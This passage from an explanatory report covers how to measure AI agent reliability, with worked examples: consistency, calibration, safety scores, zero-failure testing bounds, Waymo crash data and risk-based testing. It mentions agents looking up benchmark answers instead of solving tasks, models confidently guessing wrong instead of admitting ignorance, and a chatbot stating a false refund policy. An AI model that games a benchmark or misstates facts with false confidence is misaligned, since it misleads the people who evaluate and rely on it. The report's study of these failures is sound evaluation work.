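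The third row suits a programmer who can try five versions of some code and keep the one that passes its tests. The last row matters more for the airline, because a refund goes out on the first attempt.

Three other metrics measure how the agent works, and two of them compare its actions across runs. The first compares the mix of actions. The second compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent checks the caller's identity, opens the booking and pays the refund on one run, but opens the booking before checking identity on the next. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. The order scores about 0.33, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes. The difference matters here because the second run breaks the airline's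 rule to verify callers first.

The last consistency metric covers the resources an agent uses. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request, which makes its costs impossible to plan.

None of these metrics measures whether the agent's steps were sound. An agent that skips the identity check on every call is following a repeatable procedure, but an unsound one. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. Comparing runs with one another cannot detect such failures.

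### Robustness

To measure robustness, testers run the same tasks under normal and altered conditions and compare the results:

**robustness = accuracy under altered conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions**

If the refund agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% under altered conditions, its robustness is the ratio of the second figure to the first, 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better under the altered conditions still scores 1. They calculate it separately for faults in the agent's tools, changes in the format of its data and rephrased instructions.

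For the fault test, their software injects a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. The most common fault is a timeout, followed by server errors and refusals because of too many requests. In their published pseudocode, the same software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so the agent has to cope with a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent could work through a real outage.

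The format test changes details that should not matter. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", for example, and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.

For the rephrasing test, the language model GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. The new versions should mean the same as the original, but this is hard to guarantee. For example, one original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase names Paris, so the agent has one less step to complete.

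The ratio also compares only averages. If rephrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1, although 20 of those 100 customers would have had a different result. The tests cover only natural variation and accidental faults, so a high score does not show that an agent can resist an attacker.

### Predictability

An airline can use an imperfect agent more safely if the agent gives some warning of its failures. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They concede that more sophisticated methods exist, such as examining the probabilities inside the model, but most customers of commercial models can't use them.

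Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. Testers sort the results into groups with similar confidence and, for each group, take the gap between average confidence and the share of successes:

**calibration error = average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each group**

The calibration score is 1 minus this error. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 55% of them has an error of 0.35 and a score of 0.65.

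The airline can't determine which cases to check from good calibration alone. For that, testers measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, ties count as half, so an agent whose ratings carry no information scores 0.5. A third metric, the Brier score, reflects both properties. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence rating and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

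Two more hypothetical refund agents each succeed on 80% of requests. One reports 80% confidence every time, while the other reports 95% after each success and 30% after each failure.

| | Always 80% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The perfectly calibrated agent is the less useful of the two. With the other agent, the airline could catch every failure by sending all cases rated below 50% to its staff. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to represent the whole dimension, and it ranks these two agents correctly.

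Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues believe that calibration tests would have exposed the problem before launch. Such tests might have shown that the chatbot was overconfident in general, but the airline could have caught this answer only if the chatbot had reported less confidence in it than in its correct answers. The airline would also have needed that rating before the customer saw the answer, whereas their study collected ratings after each task was complete.

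### Rule violations and their severity

Rabanser and colleagues use the word "safety" more narrowly than safety engineers do. Their safety score covers how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the violations are:

**safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)**

A GPT-4o judge reads the record of each run, looks for violations such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks, and grades their severity. If one task contains several violations, only the worst counts.

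Suppose one refund agent commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) on 4% of calls, and another commits a severe violation (weight 1) on 1% of calls. Both have a safety score of 0.99, but few airlines would consider them equally safe.

This is why the researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. If safety made up a quarter of that average, an agent that caused a catastrophe on 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points, and a small gain in robustness could make up for it. They want any deterioration in safety to count as a breach of a fixed limit. But the safety score is also an average, so an airline that sets such a limit should apply it to the number of severe violations.

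The severity weights also depend on the researchers' cutoffs, which don't match the grading instructions. GPT-4o grades errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal information as an example. But when the researchers convert the grades into weights, they treat grades above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Exposing a customer's personal data therefore usually counts half as much as destroying data.

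### What improved across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers conclude that better performance doesn't automatically bring reliability. Their overall reliability score somewhat exaggerates the contrast with accuracy because its range is narrow. On Princeton University's dashboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.69, and the best agent reaches only 0.87. The individual metrics are better evidence, and they did not all change in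 the same way.

Calibration improved noticeably from a low level, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Some of the apparent overconfidence in earlier results came from faulty answer keys, because an agent that correctly reports that it solved a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. On the dashboard, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% for the worst agent to 99% for the best. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, the failure the airline in our example would most want to avoid.

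Outcome consistency changed little. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that weak models fail at the same tasks every time, which raises their consistency scores. The researchers offer this explanation for some results on GAIA's harder tasks.

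Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, has a discrimination score of 0.54. Its confidence ratings are barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures, so an airline could not use them to decide which refunds to review.

Most agents handled the injected faults and format changes well. They differed much more in how they handled rephrased instructions, particularly on GAIA. The researchers think rephrasing affects agents less on τ-bench because a misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions, while on GAIA it can start an entirely different web search.

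### How far the results can be trusted

The study covers two benchmarks and uses only one agent design (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools) for each. The same model might behave differently in another design, so an airline would have to repeat the measurements on its own agent before relying on them.

Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-4o, can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to compare its judgements with people's. They also expect that setting the temperature to zero made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use, since developers often need a higher setting for the best accuracy.

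The tests are also small. Each agent has 130 conversations (five runs of 26 tasks), so a refund agent that skips the identity check once in 500 calls would probably finish them all without skipping it. Showing that failures are this rare takes far more testing.

Agents can also look up a benchmark's answers instead of solving its problems. A Princeton University team reported that its agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark in three ways, including through a file that contained the correct answer alongside the question and through public websites that host the benchmark, which agents had visited in many cases. An agent that looks up the answer on every run appears both accurate and consistent. The team closed all three routes before publishing its final results.

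In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. It had no results for the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 families, so it didn't show whether the newest models had become more consistent.

### Would better models make these metrics unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so measuring accuracy is enough. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as the steady and erratic refund agents do. A model can also do well on a benchmark but much worse when customers phrase their requests differently.

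The objection is somewhat stronger when accuracy is high. An agent with an average success rate a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so outcome consistency adds little to what accuracy already shows about a very accurate agent. But an agent that is 99% accurate still fails once in 100 demands, which is far too often for an identity check that may fail only once in 10,000. At that level the airline needs to know exactly how rare failures are, and neither score is precise enough to measure that.

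The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their metrics can give each one a different weight or leave it out. This is reasonable, but it means that an agent's overall score depends on its intended use. An airline can't choose which agent to buy from a ranking based on equal weights, and has to start from the risks of its own use.

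### How often current models guess

Newer models have taken a narrower test, of whether they admit that they do not know a fact. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by a firm that compares commercial models, the main measure is the "hallucination rate". Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 varied widely:

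| Model | Developer | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | September | 54% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the September figure from Artificial Analysis' article on Gemini 4 Argon. Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. In September, GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but was far more likely to guess on the rest. Newer versions do not always guess less either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had lowered the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate, however, rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

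The guessing rate also depends on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 15% in September and 4% in October, after the firm updated its test, so the September figure in the table is not strictly comparable with the others. A model that refused to answer any questions would have a guessing rate of zero, much as an agent that always fails has a perfect consistency score.

To judge the risk, a user needs to know what share of all responses are wrong. In September, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 51% of the rest, so about 19% of all its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly, but only 7.5% of its responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis gave the two models almost equal overall scores, 43 and 42, which are close to each model's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones.

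That calculation gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one. For an airline that must honour whatever its agent tells customers about refunds, a wrong answer might cost five times what a right one is worth. With that weighting, Argon would score about 12 and GPT-6 Astra about minus 31.

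## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

To show that its refund agent skips the identity check less than once in 10,000 calls, the airline has to test the agent on about 30,000 calls and find no skipped checks. When a failure could kill people, the required number of tests is often more than anyone could run. Engineers can use several methods that require fewer tests, but each relies on an assumption that may be false.

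### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent fails on each call with probability p, and the calls are independent. The probability that it gets through n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen n clean calls can rule out any value of p that would have made such a result very unlikely. The usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5%, and the largest p that the tester cannot rule out satisfies

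**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

After n independent demands without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The numbers below come from the exact formula, and the last column uses the same reasoning for the case where the tester sees one failure.

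| Claim: fails less than once in | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Allowing for one failure raises the required number of calls by almost 60%, from 2,995 to 4,742. If the airline runs 2,995 calls and sees one failure, it can claim only that the agent fails less than once in about 630 calls. It also cannot then add another 1,747 calls and treat the test as if it had planned 4,742 from the start. An agent that fails once in 1,000 calls has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and allowing the extension raises that chance to about 7.6%. The airline should set the rule for extending a test before the test begins.

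The 95% describes the test, not the agent. It means an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit will pass at most one time in 20. Good agents can fail the test too. An agent that fails once in 3,000 calls fails a third as often as the claim allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 calls without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, an agent's failure rate must be almost 30 times lower than the limit.

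Someone also has to recognise the failures. If the person or program that checks the calls notices only half of the skipped identity checks, the bound on the rate of all failures doubles to about 6/n, because a clean result bounds only the rate of failures that the checker would notice.

### What 130 conversations can show

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on 26 τ-bench tasks five times. If an agent had succeeded in all 130 conversations and these were independent, we could be 95% confident that its failure probability was below 2.3%, or about 1 in 44.

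But five runs of one task are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a fare rule will probably misunderstand it on every run. If all five runs of a task always gave the same result, the four repeats would add nothing, and the agent would have passed only 26 tests. The bound would then be 10.9%, or about 1 in 9. A common approximation for the cases in between is

**effective number of tests = 130 ÷ (1 + 4r)**

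where r is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With r at 0.5, the 130 conversations are worth about 43, and the bound is 6.7%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate r from the results, because they contain no variation, and so should use the cautious figure of 26.

An airline that can run 130 test conversations and wants to know how rare failures are should therefore use 130 different tasks, once each. Repeating the same tasks is the right way to measure consistency. With either design, the bound on the failure rate applies to customers' requests only if the tasks are a fair sample of those requests, and benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way.

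### Why nobody could test an airliner's software for long enough

Engineers faced this problem long before they had AI agents to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

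Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed six faults from a program. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for flight control, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

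Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults cause failures only rarely, so removing each one improves the program less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

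They also derive a rule for what a clean record predicts. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program,

**probability of no failure in the next m hours = n ÷ (n + m)**

where n is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The same reasoning works for calls. Suppose the airline launches its agent after 2,995 clean test calls and then receives 30,000 calls a month. The chance that the first month passes without a failure is only about 9%, although the airline can truthfully claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

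Refund agents are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has tens of thousands of chances to fail in an hour of flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a month, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, engineers could test it to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. An airline can likewise simulate thousands of calls to its refund agent at once. The difficulty is judging the results, since a person checking 29,956 calls at three minutes each would need about 1,500 hours.

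### From 1.3 million driverless miles to 270 million

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the US. For deaths, their answer was 275 million miles without a death, as Smith (2018) reports in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. This is the zero-failure bound again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Their paper mentions neither of the 1993 results, as Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

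A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. Showing that driverless cars are better by a given margin takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles to confirm a 20% improvement in the death rate and, from a different model, 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement. These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, when Fortune quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

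Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, has since driven about 200 times as far. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, a gap too large for chance to explain. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. For a count as small as three, the method behind the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 7.75, which is still 87% below the human figure.

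Waymo could show an improvement without driving billions of miles because it measured injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, and because the improvement was large. Its record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in Waymo's 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

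The size of the benefit also varies by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that it covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

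### How a safe record and a freeway ban can both be right

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second such halt of the year in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says the state's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

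The ban and the crash record concern different roads, so they don't contradict each other. In an earlier version of the comparison, Waymo states that its human benchmarks are for surface streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Freeways were a newer and smaller part of where the cars drove, and evidence from city streets could not show how they would handle a closed lane at freeway speed.

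Even if the comparison had included every freeway mile, an average could hide a high crash rate in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles in an unusual setting and crashes there five times as often as people do. If it crashes 85% less often than people everywhere else, its overall crash rate is still about 80% below the human rate.

The department and the company were also counting different events. A car that enters a closed construction zone and hits nobody has created a hazard, but it doesn't add to the number of injury crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend tracking such events as early warnings. For example, a developer who claims that a car will not hit pedestrians can monitor whether it stays at least a metre away from them. Breaches of that distance are far more common than collisions, so they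 reveal a problem sooner. If a regulator waited for enough freeway crashes to prove that the cars were dangerous in construction zones, road workers would be at risk in the meantime.

### Sampling by expected use

The airline does not have to test every possible request. If it draws test calls at random from the requests it expects, the most common kinds appear most often in the test, and a few thousand calls can represent millions. This works only if the airline knows its mix of requests and samples it accurately. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" doesn't produce an accurate sample. They add that the test environment must reproduce the real one and that each result must be judged correctly.

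If the mix of test calls doesn't match real use, the claimed failure rate can be much too low. Suppose the airline runs 2,995 calls without a failure, 10% of them about group bookings, and claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Only about 300 calls tested group bookings, so the results are still consistent with the agent failing on 1% of them. If group bookings make up half of all requests in the holiday season, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200.

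### Deliberately stressful tests

A test made up of random calls consists mostly of easy cases. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe. They describe three ways to do this: running more tasks in less time, feeding the system difficult or corrupted inputs, and making its surroundings worse, for example with bad weather for a car or broken tools for an agent.

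Testing only the cases where a failure can happen can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check only when a caller volunteers a booking reference, and one caller in 50 does so. To keep skipped checks below 1 in 10,000 calls overall, the agent has to keep them below 1 in 200 for these callers. The airline can show this with 598 calls from such callers and no skipped checks, instead of 29,956 ordinary calls with none.

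The calculation assumes that the agent never skips the check with other callers and that the figure of one in 50 is right. If the agent also skipped the check once in 5,000 calls when the caller sounded upset, the test would miss this, and the true rate would be twice the limit. Mechanical engineers can often justify a similar assumption, because a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a light one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such continuity. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, so they regard stress tests mainly as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability. An airline that uses stress tests to find faults should still run a random sample to support its claim.

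### Prior evidence

Aircraft makers get their software certified without testing it for a million years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the makers first study the software's design and how programmers built it until they have good reason to believe that it contains no serious faults. A method called conservative Bayesian inference then combines this belief with test results. It is conservative because it assumes that, if the belief is wrong, the failure rate is the one that would make the prediction worst.

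Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it then passes n tests. If it is faulty, it fails with some unknown probability p on each demand. The chance that it passes the n tests but fails during the next 10n demands is 0.05 × [(1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)¹¹ⁿ]. This is small if p is tiny, because the program rarely fails, or if p is large, because the program would have failed the tests. At the worst value of p, the chance of a failure in the next 10n demands, given that the program passed the tests, is about 3.6%. For an observer with no prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a 91% chance.

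Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that n hours without failure justify confidence in about 10n more. They use this to extend confidence in stages. An aircraft type may need to avoid catastrophic failures for a billion hours over its whole life, but only for perhaps 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying. Ten thousand failure-free hours of testing can justify confidence in the first year, and the first year's record can then justify confidence in the second. They accept that early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable from the start.

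Most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. Someone who is 95% sure that a program has no faults already puts the chance of its ever failing at 5% or less, and the tests only reduce this to 3.6%. The conclusion is therefore justified only if the prior belief is. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

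For a language model, nobody has grounds for such a belief. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a model well enough, because its inner workings come from training and developers cannot explain them in enough detail. A refund agent that has already made mistakes in testing is certainly not free of faults. The airline could use the method for the short conventional program that blocks a payment until the caller's identity is confirmed, which is another reason to give that job to conventional software.

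Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the problem that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for systems such as flight controls. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a statistical model by Bishop shows that finding and repairing faults in service greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying meanwhile and some repairs are imperfect. This improvement depends on operators reporting every incident and on the first failures not being catastrophic.

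### Independent safeguards

Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent. The airline could then test each safeguard on 299 calls instead of testing the pair on 29,956. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption can lower the estimated failure rate. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together, independence implies about one system failure in 300 billion runs.

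Programs that different people write from the same specification do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but far more of them failed on the same input than would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for any agent. Suppose 1% of refund requests are confusing, and two AI agents each independently misjudge half of these and none of the others. Each agent then fails on 0.5% of requests, and both fail on a quarter of the confusing ones, or 1 request in 400 overall. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in 40,000 that comes from multiplying their failure rates, even though the agents do not copy each other or share any code. Two agents built on the same model could do worse, because they may misjudge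 the same half of the confusing requests. They would then fail together on 1 request in 200, and the second agent would add no protection.

In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed underneath a driverless taxi, and the taxi then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event, so a second perception system trained on similar data might have failed in the same way.

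Engineers also can't confirm with a modest test that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. To learn how often two safeguards fail together, the airline has to test them together, which takes as many calls as it had hoped to save.

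A second safeguard is still worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby see little doubt that systems with diverse parts are generally more reliable, but nobody can say in advance by how much. In the nuclear plants they describe, an operating system and a limiting system keep the reactor within safe bounds most of the time, and a separate shutdown system, which engineers have verified much more strictly, provides the guarantee. The first two reduce how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, but the safety claim does not depend on their being independent.

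### When the evidence expires

All of these methods predict future behaviour from past behaviour, so they stop working when either the system or its surroundings change. If a supplier updates the agent's model every month, the airline must either run 29,956 calls each month or explain why the update could not have affected the identity check. A change in who uses the system raises the same problem. Waymo's results differed between Phoenix and San Francisco, so a record from one city may not predict performance in another.

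Deliberate changes are easy to notice if someone records them. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the right answers to them, is harder to see. Pan and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it. Software can compare the wording of this week's requests with that of the test requests. Staff can rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers, which would reveal that a supplier had changed the model without notice. The airline can also watch for increases in tool errors, cases the agent hands over to staff, or decisions that staff reverse.

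Any alarm involves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay. Suppose the agent hands over 5% of its 1,000 daily calls, and the airline investigates on any day with more than 70 handovers. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm less than once a year. If the handover rate jumped to 10%, the airline would almost certainly know the same day, but a rise to 6% would take about 12 days to trigger the alarm. Tests that add up small deviations over many days can detect slow changes sooner.

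Skipped identity checks are too rare to monitor in this way. At the permitted limit, the agent would skip one every ten days, and staff would find it only if they examined that call. The airline therefore needs to decide in advance which events require a new test. Sensible triggers include any change to the model, prompt, tools or refund policy, a drift alarm, a launch in a new market, and a single severe failure. Pan and colleagues would match the immediate response to the problem's severity, from keeping more detailed records to pausing or isolating the agent.

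### Why incident counts are not rates

Monitoring produces a list of incidents, which is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from California, where companies testing driverless cars must record each disengagement, an occasion when a car leaves autonomous mode. The figures cover December 2017 to November 2019:

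| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times Waymo's. The rates are limited too, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count leaves out dangerous moments when the human driver failed to take over.

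Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the apparent fall of about 2% a month in Waymo's rate from no change, after allowing for monthly totals that varied more than chance alone would explain. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both trends remained clear.

Public registries of AI agent failures record what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents attempted, so Pan and colleagues use them to study causes and decline to calculate failure rates from them. An airline can avoid this problem by recording how many calls its staff examined as well as how many failures they found. If staff found 12 skipped checks in 100,000 calls in June and 18 in 200,000 calls in July, the failure rate fell by a quarter even though the number of failures rose.

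## How does a risk assessment decide which tests to run?

A hospital that wants an AI system to give early warning of sepsis could test it in hundreds of ways. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The hospital could count the cases the system catches and the false alarms it raises, check whether it works for patients with kidney disease, unplug the laboratory's computer, or hire someone to try to fool the system. It cannot do all of this thoroughly. In risk-based testing, the hospital chooses which tests to run, and how many, according to the risks that failures would create.

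Stuart Reid convenes the international working group on software-testing standards. Reid (2024), in *Risk-Based Testing for AI*, dates the approach to the early 1990s. For an AI system it comes down to seven steps:

1. Describe the use and the people it affects.
2. List the hazards.
3. Trace each hazard to the failures that could cause it.
4. Rate the likelihood and severity of each risk.
5. For each risk worth testing, choose a metric, a test technique, test data, an amount of testing and an acceptance threshold.
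6. Run the tests.
7. Reassess the risks and return to any step that the results have changed.

The order of these steps comes from ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risks of any kind. An organisation following it sets the scope, context and criteria (step 1), identifies risks (steps 2 and 3), analyses and evaluates them (step 4), treats them (steps 5 and 6) and keeps reviewing them (step 7). ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risks, lists the same stages (ISO/IEC, 2024). Organisations are supposed to use the two documents together, according to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry for the guidance, *Information technology* (2023).

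### From the use to a list of failures

Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. The system reads each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes, calculates a score, and alerts a nurse if the score passes a cut-off. The alerts affect patients with sepsis, patients who get antibiotics they don't need, and patients whose nurse has left to answer a false alarm.

*Risk management* (Deussen, 2022), a set of slides for a standards workshop, starts risk identification with what is valuable to the organisation, to individuals and to society. Assessors then look for sources of risk, existing controls and consequences. The controls matter a great deal here because nurses already check temperature and blood pressure. A missed alert therefore does harm only if the nurses miss the signs too, or if they have started to check less often because they trust the system.

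Reid recommends asking many people about risks, because each knows of different ones. A nurse knows which alarms colleagues ignore, and a technician knows how often laboratory results arrive late. If everyone overlooks an important risk, the testers will probably not test the affected part of the system thoroughly enough.

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to trace hazards to failures. For each part of a system, they ask how it could fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice in time. For AI, the technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) provides a list of parts to consider. These are development and operating processes, AI functions such as decisions, the model, the data behind it, the inputs the system receives in use, and its outputs.

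Going through that list, the hospital might find that the developer trained the model on patients unlike the hospital's (data), and that the model has learned to recognise doctors' reactions to sepsis instead of sepsis itself (model). It might also find that laboratory results arrive late (inputs), alerts go to a nurse who is off duty (outputs), and nobody retests after an update (processes).

FMEA starts from parts that fail, so on its own it can miss accidents in which every part works, like the one at the English chemical reactor. That is a reason to list the hazards first and work back to their causes, since a hazard such as untreated sepsis can exist even when no component has failed.

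### Rating the risks

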